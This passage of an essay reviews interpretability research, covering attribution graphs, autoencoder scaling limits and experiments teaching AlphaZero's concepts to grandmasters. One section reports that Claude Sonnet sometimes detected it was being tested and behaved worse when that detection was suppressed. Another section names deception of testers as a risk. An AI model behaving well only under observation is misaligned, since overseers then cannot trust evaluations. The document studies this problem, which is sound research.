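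Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but generally not to one. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

These totals exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm as a separate explanation when it is carried out by different units, and they count a working circuit again when it has one harmless extra connection. "Exclusive or" also has only four basic inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. The circular account of modular addition had to fit scores for 113 possible answers to each of 12,769 questions, which is much harder to do by accident. But two different algorithms passed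 the same causal tests in one network, so passing those tests is not enough to show that an explanation is faithful. Méloux and colleagues also found that choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one.

To match a network to an algorithm, researchers translate between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. They usually require a simple translation, such as reading off one direction in the activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), by Denis Sutter and colleagues, proves that if any translation is allowed, then under fairly mild conditions almost any network matches any algorithm for its task. The main condition is that different inputs produce different activations, because a complicated enough translation can then recover the input and carry out the algorithm itself. In one experiment, language models with random weights perfectly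 matched an algorithm for working out who receives something in a sentence, even though the models could not do the task at all.

The theorem doesn't undermine the explanation of modular addition, where the translation consists of a few sines and cosines. But it does mean that an explanation's length has to include the translation. If the translation is as complicated as the algorithm, we learn nothing about the network by finding the algorithm "in" it.

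### Tasks with known answers

These cases show that training sometimes produces weights with a short explanation. For modular addition, a few lines of trigonometry describe what more than 200,000 weights do, apart from small errors. The cases also suggest that networks sometimes use concepts familiar to humans. Nobody had described the Pizza algorithm before a network learned it, but anyone who knows what a midpoint is can follow it.

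These examples are much weaker evidence of how often such explanations exist, because researchers chose tasks where they knew what a short answer might look like. Mathematicians had studied waves on a circle and the structure of shuffles for well over a century. Stander and colleagues think projects of this kind have succeeded largely because the network's circuit reflected the true structure of the task. Even within modular arithmetic, *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found other operations harder to analyse than addition, since not all of them have a known formula of this kind. Nobody has a formula for predicting ordinary text, and Gao and colleagues accept that capable language models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

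A simple task doesn't guarantee success either, as ARC's researchers found with their tiny networks that pick out the second-largest number in a list.

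## How much of a large language model has been explained

Unlike the small networks that add numbers or combine shuffles, a commercial language model does thousands of things. To explain it, researchers replace part of the model with something easier to read and measure how much worse the model performs.

### A readable stand-in

In a transformer, attention layers alternate with MLPs, which process each token separately. A sparse autoencoder can show which features are present at one point in the model, but not how the model computes the features at the next point. A *transcoder* can replace an MLP because it receives the same input and is trained to produce the same output. Like a sparse autoencoder, it has only a few features active at a time.

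Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained transcoders in *Circuit Tracing* whose features each read from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later layers. The largest, for Claude 3.5 Haiku, has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Replacing all the model's MLPs with transcoders produces a *replacement model*, which diverges from the original because each layer's errors feed into the next.

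To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the drift. They run the original model on the prompt, record the gap between each MLP's output and the transcoder's version of it, and add the gap back as an *error term*. They also copy the original's attention patterns. If an MLP outputs 10 and the transcoder outputs 8, the error term is 2. On another prompt the gap might be −3, so the corrected model matches the original only on the input it was made for, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains. The match is no evidence that the transcoder has learned anything, because a transcoder that always output zero would match too, with the error terms supplying each MLP's entire output.

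An *attribution graph* is a diagram of what influences what in the corrected model. It includes the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions, each of which is the strength of an earlier feature multiplied by a weight. Suppose a "say Austin" feature receives 4 × 0.5 = 2 from a "Texas" feature, 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 from a "capital" feature and 0.6 from error terms. Its total input is 5, and the 12% that comes from error terms is unexplained.

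In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their graph of the replacement model's computation had a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, alongside a shortcut that bypassed Texas. When they suppressed the Texas features in Haiku itself and switched on the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the Texas step is real, because the test used Haiku and not the replacement model.

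It is harder to interpret what a graph lacks. When Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, features for the word "rabbit" were active before it started the line that ended in "rabbit", and changing them changed the line's ending. Lindsey and colleagues found such planning in about half the poems they examined. In the others, either Haiku didn't plan or the transcoder had no feature for the word Haiku had planned.

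### How much gets through

Ameisen and colleagues report a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7% for Haiku's transcoder and 11.5% for that of a smaller, 18-layer research model, where zero would mean a perfect copy. Without error terms, the smaller model's replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were fairly hard, since the researchers left out tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with at least 80% confidence.

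A modest reconstruction error can make a language model much worse at predicting text. In 2024, OpenAI researchers replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with their reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features. GPT-4 then predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth as much computation.

Two further scores measure how much of an attribution graph comes from error terms. The *completeness score* is the share of input to the important nodes that comes from features or tokens. The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the prompt. On one prompt, a graph for the 18-layer model scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. The replacement score is lower because errors accumulate over successive steps. If a fifth of the input at every step comes from errors, we can trace 64% of the influence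 back through two steps and 41% through four.

*CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents software for training such transcoders, reports better scores, about 0.95 for completeness and 0.8 for replacement, for the small open models GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. These models are much smaller than Haiku and were tested on different prompts, so the figures don't show that coverage of large models has improved.

A complete graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, which is too many to read, so researchers prune it. For one prompt that asks for an acronym, the graph's completeness is 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55, and 0.58 with 27. The 27-node graph is the easiest to understand, but it leaves out about 40% of what drives the answer.

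Ameisen and colleagues also tested whether the corrected model responds to disturbances in the same way as the original. One layer after a disturbance, the two models' activations had changed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). The similarity was much lower after further layers. A graph is therefore more reliable for one or two steps than for a long chain.

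Perhaps the most informative figure is a rough estimate by Lindsey and colleagues that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even these successes capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. According to Anthropic's summary for general readers, understanding the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human work.

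The other three quarters may still be explainable, because some of the failures have a known cause in the method. The graphs don't explain attention patterns. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later stops at "Aunt", the graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" came earlier, but not why the model attended to that earlier word. The graphs also omit inactive features, which can matter. Haiku has "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress, so to explain why it answers a question about Michael Jordan, we need to know what kept those features off.

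In other cases, the error terms hide the part of the computation that researchers want to explain. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a malware request with scrambled spelling and capitals, and it refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led to the refusal.

### What happens with a larger dictionary

We might learn more about the unexplained part by measuring how it changes as the dictionary, the list of available features, grows. If the error keeps falling towards zero, the missing features could be found with a large enough dictionary. If the error levels off, the rest may have no short description, which would be opacity of incompressibility, or it may have one that isn't a sum of a few features. We could recognise the second case if a different method got the error below the old limit with explanations no longer than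 before.

For one layer of GPT-4, OpenAI fitted a formula that Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, write as

$$L(n,k)=A(k)\,n^{-\alpha(k)}+B(k).$$

Here $L$ is the reconstruction error, $n$ is the number of features in the dictionary, and $k$ is the number active at a time. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second, $B(k)$, is the lowest error any dictionary can reach with only $k$ active features. OpenAI's value for $\alpha$ was 0.181 when $k$ was 50, so doubling the dictionary cuts the first term by about 12%, and cutting that term in half takes about 46 times as many features. Even without the limit set by $B(k)$, progress would be slow enough to count as serious opacity of scale.

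*Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) reports more recent figures for autoencoders of four sizes, trained on one layer of Llama-3.1 8B with an average of 32 active features per token. "Variance explained" is the share of the variation in activations that the autoencoder reproduces.

| Features in the dictionary | Variance explained | Gain from the last doubling |
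|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 65.3% | |
| 32,000 | 68.1% | 2.8 points |
| 64,000 | 70.3% | 2.2 points |
| 128,000 | 72.0% | 1.7 points |

Their fitted curve levels off at 76%, which would leave 24% of the variation unexplained however large the dictionary became. But this limit is extrapolated from four dictionary sizes and applies only to explanations with 32 active features. Another of their autoencoders, with a dictionary of only 32,000 features but around 100 active per token, reached 76.3%. The plateau therefore seems to be largely due to the limit of 32 active features, although the other autoencoder also chose its active features by a different rule, which may account for some of the gain.

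Allowing more active features always improves the reconstruction eventually, but it can do so without explaining the activations. Each activation in this layer is a list of 4,096 numbers. A dictionary with two features for each number, one for positive values and one for negative, would reproduce every activation perfectly with up to 4,096 features active, but it would only be copying the list.

The results show that the activations have a great deal of structure. If they were 4,096 independent random numbers, I estimate that no dictionary of 128,000 features could explain more than about 20% of the variance with 32 active at a time, because there wouldn't be enough combinations to choose from. The actual figure is 72%. The remaining 28% might have no short description, and even a perfect description of the activations at one layer wouldn't explain how the model computes them.

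### Curves and straight lines

Zaher and colleagues suggest that the floor may come from the method. A sparse autoencoder builds activations out of straight directions, but a model may arrange some concepts along curves. Networks that do modular addition, for example, arrange numbers in a circle.

Suppose activations lie on a circle and only one feature can be active at a time. With 12 evenly spaced directions, the points farthest from any direction are 15 degrees away, and the reconstruction misses $\sin^2 15^\circ$, or 6.7%, of their squared length. With 24 directions, it misses 1.7%. Adding more directions reduces the error but never eliminates it, although a point's angle on the circle describes it completely. If two features can be active at once, four directions (north, south, east and west) are enough to reproduce every point exactly.

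To test the idea, Zaher and colleagues made 150 artificial data sets that varied in curvature and number of dimensions. Autoencoders reproduced the flat ones almost perfectly. The number of dimensions mainly determined how fast the error fell as the dictionary grew, and curvature best predicted the error remaining with the largest dictionary.

Zaher and colleagues examined 844 published autoencoders covering all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. Larger dictionaries reduced the error less in layers where the activations were more curved, and curvature predicted this better than a layer's depth did. Only six layers had enough dictionary sizes to estimate a floor below which the error would not fall, and the floors were higher in the more curved layers. They leave open whether such a floor exists or the error would keep falling very slowly.

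The transcoder results also suggest that better methods would help. Ameisen and colleagues compared their cross-layer transcoder with ordinary transcoders, which each imitate a single MLP. On the same prompt and with the same total number of features, the replacement score was 0.37 with the ordinary transcoders and 0.61 with the cross-layer one. They found "large but diminishing returns" from adding features, and switching to the cross-layer design made the biggest difference.

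Some of that gain may come from representing the original model less faithfully. When the prompt was "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the ordinary transcoders showed a chain of seven steps in which Copenhagen features activated one another layer by layer. The cross-layer version collapsed this chain into a single early step. This makes the graph easier to read, but if the original model goes through the chain, the graph misrepresents how the model works.

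### Good scores from the wrong features

An autoencoder can reproduce activations well without finding the features that produced them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tested this on artificial data made from known features. Three of four leading designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features. Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so the same check can't be run on one. Koriagin's 72% therefore can't be taken as the share of the model that is understood.

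Larger dictionaries can also divide a concept into pieces too small to be useful. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Each feature covered only some of the contexts, and features became narrower as the transcoder grew, so the researchers grouped related ones by hand. In their perturbation tests, larger transcoders also matched the original model slightly less well. Reconstruction error can therefore fall without the account of the mechanism improving.

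In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders help with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. They compared autoencoder features with a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the activations fitted to labelled examples. The probe did better and needed little compute, and the team gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) had similar results on other tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. Autoencoders at first looked promising for finding misleading correlations and bad data, but simpler methods did about as well.

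These results are discouraging for autoencoders, but not necessarily for understanding models. If a weighted sum can detect harmful intent, the activations contain that information in a very simple form, and the autoencoder lost it or scattered it over many features. However, a probe works only for concepts that people can already label, and it doesn't show how the model computes the concept or whether the model uses it.

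By the end of 2025 the DeepMind team had changed direction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a move from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems where researchers can measure their progress. The team members making this judgement about where effort is most useful have long experience of the ambitious approach (Neel Nanda, who leads the team, also led the work on modular addition). I'd give their judgement some weight as evidence that full explanations take a lot of work to find, though it is hardly evidence that they don't exist.

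### Rewording the question

An explanation should still hold after a change that doesn't affect meaning. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) replaced words in sentences with synonyms from a standard dictionary database and compared the 20 most active features before and after. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of 20 that share 15 features contain 25 different features, so the overlap is 15/25 = 0.6.

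| Model | Tool | One synonym | Synonyms throughout | Full rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
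| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

The figures are averages over layers. An overlap of 0.37 means that about 11 of the 20 features stay on the list, and 0.79 means about 18. The overlap can fall this far, and a different synonym might lower it further. In Ladner and Althoff's main example, a small rewording changes the top features for a sentence about culturing a pathogen to features about workplace culture. An auditor who relied on those features would block the original request and allow the reworded one.

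The features may change partly because the models themselves process the new sentence differently. Ladner and Althoff acknowledge that the underlying model predicts a different next word after 21% of the single-synonym changes. If the model processes the new sentence differently, a faithful tool should show different features. Synonyms from a database also don't always mean the same thing in context. A cleaner test would use only the cases where the model's behaviour stays the same, and check whether the features still change.

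Ladner and Althoff also retrained GPT-2's autoencoder to stay accurate on reworded inputs. This lowered the upper limit they could prove for its error by about 90%, and the new autoencoder used 81% fewer active features. The gain in accuracy with fewer features is encouraging, and another sign that the published tools can be improved considerably. Even so, only two or three of the top 20 features could be proven to survive every rewording they considered.

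### One task, several circuits

A circuit can also stop working when the task changes slightly. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, made several versions of four simple tasks, such as adding two numbers or remembering which object is in which box. They looked for a circuit for each version in three language models, then tested each circuit on another version of the same task. In 43 of the 136 pairs of versions, both circuits worked on the other's version. In 86 pairs only one did, and in 7 neither did.

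Some of the failures were large. In one model, a circuit found on questions about the first object in a list recovered 93% of the model's performance on those questions, but only 27% on questions about the eighth. Performance fell gradually with distance along the list, as did the share of connections the circuits had in common. The model seems to reuse some parts throughout, so each position doesn't need an entirely new explanation.

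Rai and colleagues also showed that the usual test can't detect when a circuit combines separate mechanisms. They put addition problems and questions about boxes in one data set and searched for a single circuit. The circuit they found recovered 92% of performance on addition and 70% on boxes, at least as much as the circuits found for each task separately. Yet the addition circuit was useless for boxes, and the box circuit recovered only 12% on addition, so the single circuit was mostly a combination of two mechanisms. A circuit that passes the test may therefore contain several mechanisms, and a researcher who expects only one could easily misread it.

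This matters for incompressibility because a full explanation of a task has to include every mechanism the model uses for it. If a model uses five methods for different kinds of addition, the explanation is five times as long as it first appeared, though it may still be short compared with the network. Rai and colleagues found no pair of addition circuits that failed to transfer in both directions. Nobody has counted how many mechanisms a typical ability needs. Circuit discovery is computationally hard in the worst case, and even small networks can have many circuits that fit. A failure to transfer could therefore mean that the search found a poor circuit when a more general one existed.

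### Predicting and changing behaviour without explaining it

Most of this research uses short texts, whereas companies now use models as agents that take many steps. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, studied a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as it used live websites. At each step it had to choose from a list of possible actions, and 32.6% of the time it made up one that wasn't on the list, such as typing into a search box that didn't exist.

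A linear probe could predict these errors before the model had written anything. Given one step that led to an error and one that didn't, it ranked them correctly about 80% of the time. Pushing the activations along a direction taken from a probe corrected 85% of the errors and spoiled 7% of the valid actions. When Aghzal and colleagues instead adjusted the attention heads and MLPs that seemed responsible, they fixed at most 8.9% of the errors. Ready-made sparse autoencoders gave no interpretable features that accounted for the errors.

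The researchers could predict the error and mostly correct it, but they couldn't say why the model made it, partly because the cause varied. In about half of the valid steps, the model had used the same item before and could find it in its own history, so damaging the list of actions made little difference. The direction also lost much of its effect after a small change in how the prompt listed the actions, so it doesn't simply represent "this action doesn't exist".

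Developers have used the same kind of steering to assess models before release. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, points to Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet, which sometimes detected that it was being tested. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, its good behaviour there is weak evidence of how it will behave in use. Anthropic's researchers found directions connected with this detection and suppressed them, and in some tests the model then behaved worse. Nanda notes that this simple method was more effective than complex ones. It answers an important question that outputs alone could not have settled, whether detecting a test affects the model's behaviour. It does not explain how the model detects a test, and the researchers cannot be sure they found every direction involved.

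Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs, too, can sometimes reveal worrying steps in a model's reasoning that its answers don't show. An audit can establish that a harmful mechanism exists by finding it and confirming it through an intervention in the original model. If the audit finds nothing, a harmful mechanism could still be in the error terms or the attention patterns, or be active only on prompts that nobody tried.

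In their review of the field, Barez and colleagues use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people know about how they do it. They warn that this gap may widen as models grow. They also think it is unclear whether current methods can catch the failures that ordinary testing misses, such as a model that deceives its testers.

### Mistaken labels

Even the features that researchers have found and named may be mislabeled. Ameisen and colleagues could check their labels for addition because they could run Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Haiku combines several methods to add. For 36 + 59, some features estimate the size of the answer, while others look up its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9.

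Ameisen and colleagues had named features by looking at example texts, and checking those names against the full set of sums exposed many mistakes. For instance, they had labeled a feature "the answer ends in 5" when it was actually for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". The two look alike on most texts, but 7 + 8 would activate only a feature for answers ending in 5. They expect such errors to be worse for subjects like refusal, where there may be dozens of similar features and no complete list of cases to check them against.

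In these cases the right name was available, but people chose the wrong one. An error term is harder to name because it doesn't give people examples to read. It may contain a familiar concept that the dictionary had no room for, a curve that the method can't represent, or a concept that no human has, and people can't tell which from its size.

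## Whether people can learn a machine's concepts

The unexplained part of a model could contain concepts that no human can acquire. Philosophers were arguing about whether such concepts exist long before anyone could look inside a large network. More recently, researchers have tried to teach a machine's concepts to people.

### Rats and prime numbers

Since the 1970s the linguist Noam Chomsky has distinguished problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which they are not. In one of his examples, rats can learn complicated mazes, but not one where they have to turn right only at junctions 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on, because they can't form the concept of a prime number. Humans are animals too, so Chomsky expects some questions to be beyond us in the same way.

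In 1989 the philosopher Colin McGinn called this kind of limit cognitive closure. A mind is closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to grasp that property. McGinn thinks human minds are closed to the property of the brain that produces consciousness. We learn about consciousness through introspection and about the brain through the senses. Because neither method shows us both, he thinks neither can reveal the link between them.

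The comparison with animals makes it plausible that humans have some limit, but it gives little indication of where that limit is. Unlike rats, people have writing and algebra, which they use to work with things they can't imagine. For example, engineers calculate every day in spaces with 4,096 dimensions, which nobody can picture. No machine is known to grasp McGinn's candidate, either.

Donald Davidson argued in 1974 that the idea of a conceptual scheme we could never translate makes no sense. If we could translate nothing that a creature said, we would have no grounds for thinking it was speaking. If we could translate most of it, we would have to assume that the creature largely agreed with us, and then we couldn't clearly tell whether the rest expressed different concepts or just different beliefs.

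This argument is less convincing for networks than for speakers, because we don't have to rely on translation. If a network reliably sorts pictures into blick and not blick, and changing one direction in its activations changes how it sorts them, we have good evidence that it uses some pattern, even before we know what the pattern is. Thomas Nagel made a more general objection in 1986. He imagined people who never develop past a mental age of nine. They could never understand general relativity, but it would still be true, and we may be in the same position with other truths.

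The physicist David Deutsch claims in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can understand anything that can be explained. A person with enough paper and patience can carry out any computation that a computer can, including whatever goes on in a superior mind. Deutsch concludes that such a mind could differ from ours only in speed and memory, both of which people can extend with tools. If he is right, a neural network's concepts are hard for people to learn only because of the amount of computation involved.

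But a clerk could work through Kimi K3's arithmetic without understanding it. Deutsch's argument therefore also requires that people can understand every explanation, not just execute it. The best support for this is that humans have worked out what stars are made of and how atoms behave, though evolution never selected for either ability. That counts against a narrow limit on human understanding, but we would have the same successes if there were other things we could never understand.

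### The Principle of Explanatory Optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the term *alien concepts* for concepts that affect a model's behaviour but that people can't translate into human terms. Their strong Principle of Explanatory Optimism is that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence in a certain class. The weak principle is that people can understand most of it. They argue that interpretability research depends on an assumption of this kind.

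Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for future work which class of intelligences the principle covers, and they do not argue that either version is true. They give some idea of what counts as understandable. The explanation should be in a form people can read, and its length should grow more slowly than the number of parameters. People may take as long as they need and use memory aids and other tools.

The principle therefore rules out two kinds of opacity. A network with no short explanation would be a counterexample even if it used only familiar concepts, and so would a network with a short explanation in terms of *blick*. The condition on length is also very loose, since it allows an explanation of $N/\log_2 N$ symbols for a network with $N$ parameters. For a trillion parameters, that is about 25 billion symbols, which would take roughly 800 years to read at one per second.

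Ayonrinde and Jaburi think interpretability needs at least the weak principle because researchers can't explain a model to people if people can't understand most of its concepts. They say a convincing argument against the principle should make interpretability researchers reconsider what they work on. They seem right about explanations meant for people, but not about ARC's, which only an algorithm has to read. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that "most" could mean most of the variance in a model's behaviour, but that definition could leave out something rare and important.

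They also distinguish two ways the principle could be true. Networks and people might end up with the same concepts, in which case there would be nothing to teach. Or their concepts might differ, but people could learn the network's if given the right explanation. They give no worked example of a concept that humans lack. To show that networks rely on concepts that aren't obvious to humans, they cite research on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a network misclassify them.

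### Concepts that have no name yet

People can often learn a concept that nobody has put into words. Male and female chicks look almost identical on the day they hatch, yet professional sorters can separate about 1,000 an hour with over 98% accuracy, a skill that traditionally took years of practice. In 1987 Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar asked people with no experience to identify the sex of chicks in 18 photographs, and they did only slightly better than guessing. The researchers then told them where to look and how to tell the sexes apart by whether the shape there was rounded or flat. On the same photographs, the beginners then did about as well as experts.

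Before someone wrote down the rule, telling male chicks from female ones looked a lot like recognising blick. If experts can't explain a skill, or beginners can't learn it from examples, that may only mean that nobody has found the right description.

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim proposed inventing words for concepts that our existing vocabulary lacks. Their method adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary. The model represents each word as a list of numbers. Training on examples of the kind of answer the new word should produce adjusts that word's list and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. They made one word that controls the length of an answer and another that makes a model's answers more varied.

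In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt and colleagues made new words for flattery, incorrect answers and some more complicated concepts. They then asked the model to define each word, and checked the definition by putting it into a prompt in place of the word and testing whether the model behaved the same way. Some definitions contained what they call machine-only synonyms, words that look unrelated to people but have a similar effect on the model.

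A machine-only synonym is an association that people don't share, but they may still be able to learn the concept involved. For instance, if an odd word makes a model's answers shorter, people can still understand "shorter". The new words were also mostly for things people could already describe, and the model had to learn them. To test whether a model's concepts are opaque to people, an experiment would have to ask people to learn to apply a word for something in the model that they had no concept of before.

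### Lessons from AlphaZero

The closest anyone has come to that experiment is in chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from AlphaZero and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. In an earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) thank the players by name: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave.

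AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations with the help of its network. The search ends with a preferred line of play and several rejected ones. Schut and colleagues assumed that AlphaZero prefers a line because of some concept, and that the concept is a direction $v$ in the network's activations. If $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ are the activations $t$ moves into the preferred line and a rejected one, they look for

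$$\min \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^+\ \ge\ v\cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for every } t\le T.$$

The condition means that the concept is at least as strong in the preferred line at every step. When the plan is to avoid something, the inequality goes the other way. Minimising $\lVert v\rVert_1$, the sum of the sizes of the entries in $v$, keeps most of them at zero. (The search also has to exclude a $v$ that is zero everywhere, which meets the condition trivially.)

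This produces a great many candidates, some of which represent familiar ideas or apply to only one position. To find advanced concepts, Schut and colleagues used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, chose different moves. They then checked whether another network could learn each concept. For this they used an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. Networks trained on positions illustrating a concept improved much more on that concept than networks trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

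The last filter, for novelty, kept a concept if directions taken from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better than directions taken from human games. It removed 27.1% of the concepts that reached it, leaving about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original candidates.

As further evidence that AlphaZero encodes knowledge people lack, Schut and colleagues compared how many independent directions were needed to represent AlphaZero's games and human games inside the network. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games took 8,269 directions and human games took 7,857, a difference of about 5%. They treat the number of directions as a rough proxy for the number of concepts. But the extra directions might also represent unusual arrangements of pieces, which needn't involve any new idea.

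Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and took a test on new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
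| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 52 |

(The article prints the fourth player's second score as 7 of 15, but the improvement it reports fits 7 of 16.)

All four players improved, and together they went from 25% to 46%. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which the article calls statistically significant. That error looks too small, because eight rises, three ties and two falls that add up to 11 puzzles can't have a standard error below about 0.32. The gain would probably still be significant at 0.32, but by a much narrower margin. If we count only whether each score rose or fell, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 would happen by chance about 11% of the time.

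The more serious problem is that there was no control group of grandmasters. Someone who has just studied twelve surprising solutions may start looking for surprising moves everywhere, without having learned any particular concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but think top players are less susceptible because they already look for such moves. Another group of players could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to random positions and then taken the same test, but the paper reports that comparison only for the machine pupils.

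### What the grandmasters learned

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved the bishop past e3 to g5, to provoke Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The bishop ends up on the same square, but Black's pawn has moved, which leaves Black's king less protected. White can now give up the queen, usually valued at nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six and still have the better game, whereas the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved.

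The grandmaster who studied this concept went from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas, though players rarely sacrifice a queen for a long-term advantage. The combination surprised the grandmaster. Schut and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero often differs from humans in this way. It gives less weight to the value of pieces and more to space and activity, and it switches readily between the two sides of the board. A concept that combines familiar parts in an unfamiliar way is much easier to learn than blick.

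Nobody has managed to say exactly what the concept is. Schut and colleagues describe it as using tactical threats to reach long-term goals, but they warn that this description may be incomplete and that it isn't obvious what the puzzles have in common. So a grandmaster may have learned something that neither the grandmaster nor the researchers can define. Or the puzzles may not share one concept, and the player may simply have got better at predicting AlphaZero.

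With another concept, one player found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle but not in a later one, where AlphaZero advanced a pawn on the edge of the board instead of prioritizing material. Schut and colleagues suggest that this concept may be inherently difficult, or that the player needed more examples. The player had only four examples and limited time to study them, so this failure is weak evidence that people can't learn the concept.

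The filters also limit what the experiment can show about AlphaZero as a whole. The researchers chose concepts that a machine could learn quickly from a few positions. If AlphaZero also has concepts that nobody could learn that way, the filters would have removed them before a grandmaster saw them.

### Go players after AlphaGo

Go offers a much larger sample, though without a controlled experiment. Minkyu Shin and colleagues studied 5.8 million moves, Scientific American reported in 2023. They found that professional players began making more new moves after programs surpassed them, and concluded that the players' decisions also improved. In *The dual edges of AI* (2025), Choi, Kang and colleagues likewise found that professionals learned from the programs, though their play also became less diverse.

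TuesdayBornWhale (2025), a competitive Go player who regularly trains with AI, disagrees in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* and thinks Shin's own data suggest that AI has had minimal impact on human performance. Even a clear improvement might not mean that players had learned a program's concepts, because they can memorise the openings it plays most often without learning why they work.

A match in 2023 gives better evidence that people can use a machine's idea. Researchers had trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, and it found an attack. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, studied the attack and then, without a computer's help, used it to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program. He slowly surrounded a large group of the program's stones while playing elsewhere to draw its moves away. Pelrine couldn't have won those games just by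 being more alert. But the idea can be described in a sentence, so it was never likely to be beyond human understanding.

### Patterns that people don't see

Image classifiers are a better place to look for blick. A change too small for people to notice can make a classifier call a dog a cat. Many researchers considered this a malfunction until Andrew Ilyas and colleagues published *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* in 2019.

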